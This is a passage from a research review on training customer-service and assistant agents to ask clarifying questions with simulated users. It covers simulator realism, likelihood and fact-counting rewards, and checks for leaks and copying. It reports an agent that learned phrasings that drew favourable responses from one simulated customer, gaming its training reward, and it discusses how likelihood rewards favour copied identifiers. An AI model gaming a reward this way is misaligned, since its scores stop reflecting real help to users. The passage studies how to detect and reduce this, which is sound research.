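Even an accurate simulated user can have habits that a questioner learns to exploit. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LOGIGEN* with a customer-service agent built on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer at two temperatures, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The customer was highly repetitive at 0.1 and much more varied at 1.0.

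The agent trained with the repetitive customer earned higher training rewards and reached them sooner. It also kept its high scores when tested with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer. But with GPT-4.1 as the customer, its score on retail tasks peaked after 600 to 700 updates and then fell sharply. The agent trained with the varied customer had steady or improving scores with GPT-4.1 and eventually overtook the other agent.

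Zeng and colleagues conclude that the first agent had learned phrasings that drew favourable responses from one particular simulated customer. They infer this from the scores without identifying the phrasings, and they seem to have done only one run at each temperature.

Their reward depended on the state of the database, so the agent couldn't raise it just by getting the customer to say the right words. A reward based on likelihood gain is probably easier to exploit, because the customer's words raise it directly. Nobody appears to have repeated the temperature test with a likelihood reward.

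### How real users differ

None of the three training runs for clarifying questions tested its questioner on people, who can be harder to help than simulated users. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) compared real and simulated users on τ-bench with the same GPT-5.5 agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of interactions with real users and 82.4 to 84.4% of those with three frontier models playing the user. With two small Qwen models as the user, its success rate was 15 to 16 points lower than with people.

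Frontier models make the task too easy when they simulate users. Phan and colleagues attribute this to the models' training as assistants, which makes them helpful and explicit. Simulators trained to imitate users came within 10.3 points of the human result.

To describe what real users do differently, Phan and colleagues had GPT-5.6 look for uncooperative behaviour in 2,155 conversations in which people had also recorded their thoughts. They grouped the results into 13 patterns. The most common was judging an answer by a standard the user had never stated (285 instances), followed by adding or tightening requirements after the assistant had made progress (94) and refusing to answer a clarifying question or answering only part of it (78). These counts come from one collection of conversations and may not hold for users in general.

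Each pattern causes a different problem for a likelihood reward:

- If a user doesn't answer, the gain is near zero, however good the question was.
- If a user has a standard that they can't put into words, a direct question about it may earn nothing, although showing them a draft might reveal it.
- If a user changes the goal, the target text is out of date. A user who sees a pasta recipe and then asks for it to be gluten-free has given the assistant valuable information, but it earns no reward if the target doesn't mention gluten.

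Training with more realistic simulated users may produce better agents. Phan and colleagues trained agents with either GPT-5.5 or their own 9-billion-parameter simulator as the user, then tested them in eight environments with nine other models as the user. Agents trained with the purpose-built simulator scored 29.5 on average, compared with 26.1 for those trained with GPT-5.5, and did better with all nine test users. But the agents were trained on task rewards and the test users were all simulated, so the improvement may not carry over to a likelihood reward or to people.

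Real users also tend to bring up requirements over the course of a conversation. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) use the term "front-loading" for when a simulated user states them all at the start. Front-loading leaves the questioner little to ask about, since the goal is already probable before the first question. If the simulated user instead reveals everything in the first reply, the first question gets all the credit.

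Zhou and colleagues built simulated users with ten deliberate faults, including front-loading, to test which measures of realism would detect them. Sets of measures from three earlier studies each detected five or six faults, while the team's own set detected all ten. Their best measure for front-loading compares how often real and simulated users take actions such as refining a request or reporting a bug. It ranked normal dialogues above front-loaded ones 96% of the time when every dialogue in the faulty set was front-loaded, but only 56% of the time when one in ten was. It could therefore easily miss a simulated user that gives its goal away only occasionally.

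Another measure from Zhou and colleagues compares the share of a conversation's important information that real users supply with the share that simulated users supply. If real users supply half and simulated users supply three quarters, the odds are 1 to 1 for real users and 3 to 1 for simulated ones, and the score is 100 divided by 3, or about 33 out of 100. This could help detect a simulated user that recites its goal, though they designed the measure to test agents, not to check a training reward.

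### Checking for leaks and copying

A developer can test for leaks before training by giving the simulated user the same vague question, such as "Anything else?", at a few hundred points in recorded dialogues. The average gain should be close to zero, and irrelevant questions should produce no gain either. With Deng and colleagues' first customer, the vague question would presumably have produced a high gain, revealing the problem before the questioner learned to exploit it.

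To test for copying, the developer can have another model reword the replies without changing the facts, then score them again. Ordinary rewording leaves identifiers intact, so if the agent could look up a number, the reworded reply should describe it instead. In the gift card example, the gain would drop from 1.16 to 0.29 nats per token, so three quarters of the reward came from the exact string. The comparison matters most between questions from the same group, because if rewording changes which question ranks first, training is partly rewarding the choice of words.

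During training, the developer can also test saved versions of the questioner with a different model playing the user, as Zeng and colleagues did. If the reward keeps rising but success with the second user falls, the questioner has probably adapted to the first. The other two checks are only proposals, since no published run appears to have used them on clarifying questions.

### Changing how the reply is scored

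Several changes to the scoring could reduce the bias toward exact words. The table applies them to the three replies in the gift card example. The rules use different units, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Scoring rule | Full identifier | "The gift card on my account" | Size and colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 1.16 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Average probability | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
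| Log-probability, at most 1 nat per token | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Log-probability, ignoring copied strings of four or more tokens | 0 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Log-probability, digits removed from the target | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Number of facts learned | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Averaging probabilities or capping the gain on each token reduces the identifier's advantage over the size and colour, but the full identifier still gets four times the reward of the paraphrase. Capping the total gain, as CIGAsk does, would be worse for a target this long, because all three replies gain more than 2 nats in total and would get the same maximum reward.

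Ignoring copied strings overcorrects. A question now gets no reward when the customer answers with the full identifier, but it still gets one when the customer paraphrases, so a precise answer counts against the question. The program could ignore the same tokens in every reply in the group, but if it ignored the whole identifier, no question about payment would be rewarded.

Removing only the digits from the target works better. Both replies about payment then earn the same reward, and the questioner still has a reason to ask because the target keeps the words "gift card". Someone has to decide which values the agent can look up. This is feasible in a shop with a fixed set of tools but harder elsewhere. Deng and colleagues already rewrite their goals, so they would only need to change the rule that preserves these values.

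Another option is to paraphrase every reply before scoring it during training. This requires generating extra text for each rollout, and the paraphrase may lose a detail. It also does little about identifiers unless the paraphrasing model knows which ones to replace. There seems to be no published test of whether paraphrasing reduces the bias in clarifying questions, and the same is true of most of the other changes in the table. Yu and colleagues tested average probability, but on reasoning problems.

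### Counting facts

The last rule in the table, from *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026), rewards questions for the number of hidden facts they bring out and doesn't use likelihood. The paper starts with 4,930 detailed requests that people had sent to a commercial assistant. Models listed the facts in each request, six on average, and rewrote the request to leave some of them vague or missing. For example, they removed the location, occasion, budget and need for a private room from a request for a Japanese restaurant in Palo Alto.

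The simulated user has a table of the missing facts and discloses one only when a question matches it. If a question matches several, the user discloses them all, and a question that matches none gets a reply like "I haven't decided yet". Another model then identifies which facts the reply revealed. If a question brings out n new facts, its reward is

$$\alpha \min(n, n_{\max}) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(F_k - \lambda L_k\right).$$

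The first term, weighted by α, rewards new facts up to a limit. The second averages over K ways the conversation might continue. F is the F1 score for how well the final answer covers the facts in the original request, L is the number of further questions, and λ is the penalty for each one. A question that brings out nothing new scores below the average future value at that point, because it uses up a turn.

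Zhang and colleagues collected the questions and replies in advance, so no simulated user had to respond during training. They gave a stronger model the missing facts and had it propose several questions at each point. The questioner, which was not given those facts, learned to favour the proposals with the highest rewards.

Before training, Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters asked clarifying questions on 2.0% of the vaguest requests. After training, it asked them on 91.2% of the vaguest requests and only 5.2% of complete ones. Coverage on the vaguest requests rose from 0.38 to 0.67. A version trained only to imitate the highest-scoring conversations reached 0.63, so most of the improvement didn't depend on comparing good questions with worse ones.

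If the reward counts facts, the gift card's number adds no more to the reward than a description of the card, provided the model that identifies facts detects both. On 50 replies, the model's agreement with two human readers was 0.80 and 0.79, close to the readers' agreement with each other (0.84, where 1 is perfect). Those replies came from simulated users, and replies from real users may be harder to interpret.

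A count has its own biases. It gives the same credit for a minor preference as for a fact that changes the whole answer. The second term corrects for this if the minor preference leads to a worse conversation later. A count can also encourage the questioner to pack several requests into one question, up to the limit. As with any list written in advance, useful information gets no credit if it isn't on the list.

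Zhang and colleagues used the same simulated user to build the training data and to run the main test, and they kept its temperature at 0.1 for consistency. The same setting made Zeng and colleagues' agent brittle, although Zhang and colleagues, unlike them, train on a fixed set of conversations. The questioner improved on two other benchmarks without further training, so it hadn't only adapted to one simulated user. Zhang and colleagues expect smaller gains with real people, who may answer only in part or refuse to elaborate.

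They didn't compare a counting reward with a likelihood reward. A fair test would train two copies of the same questioner on the same requests, one with each reward, and have people answer their questions.
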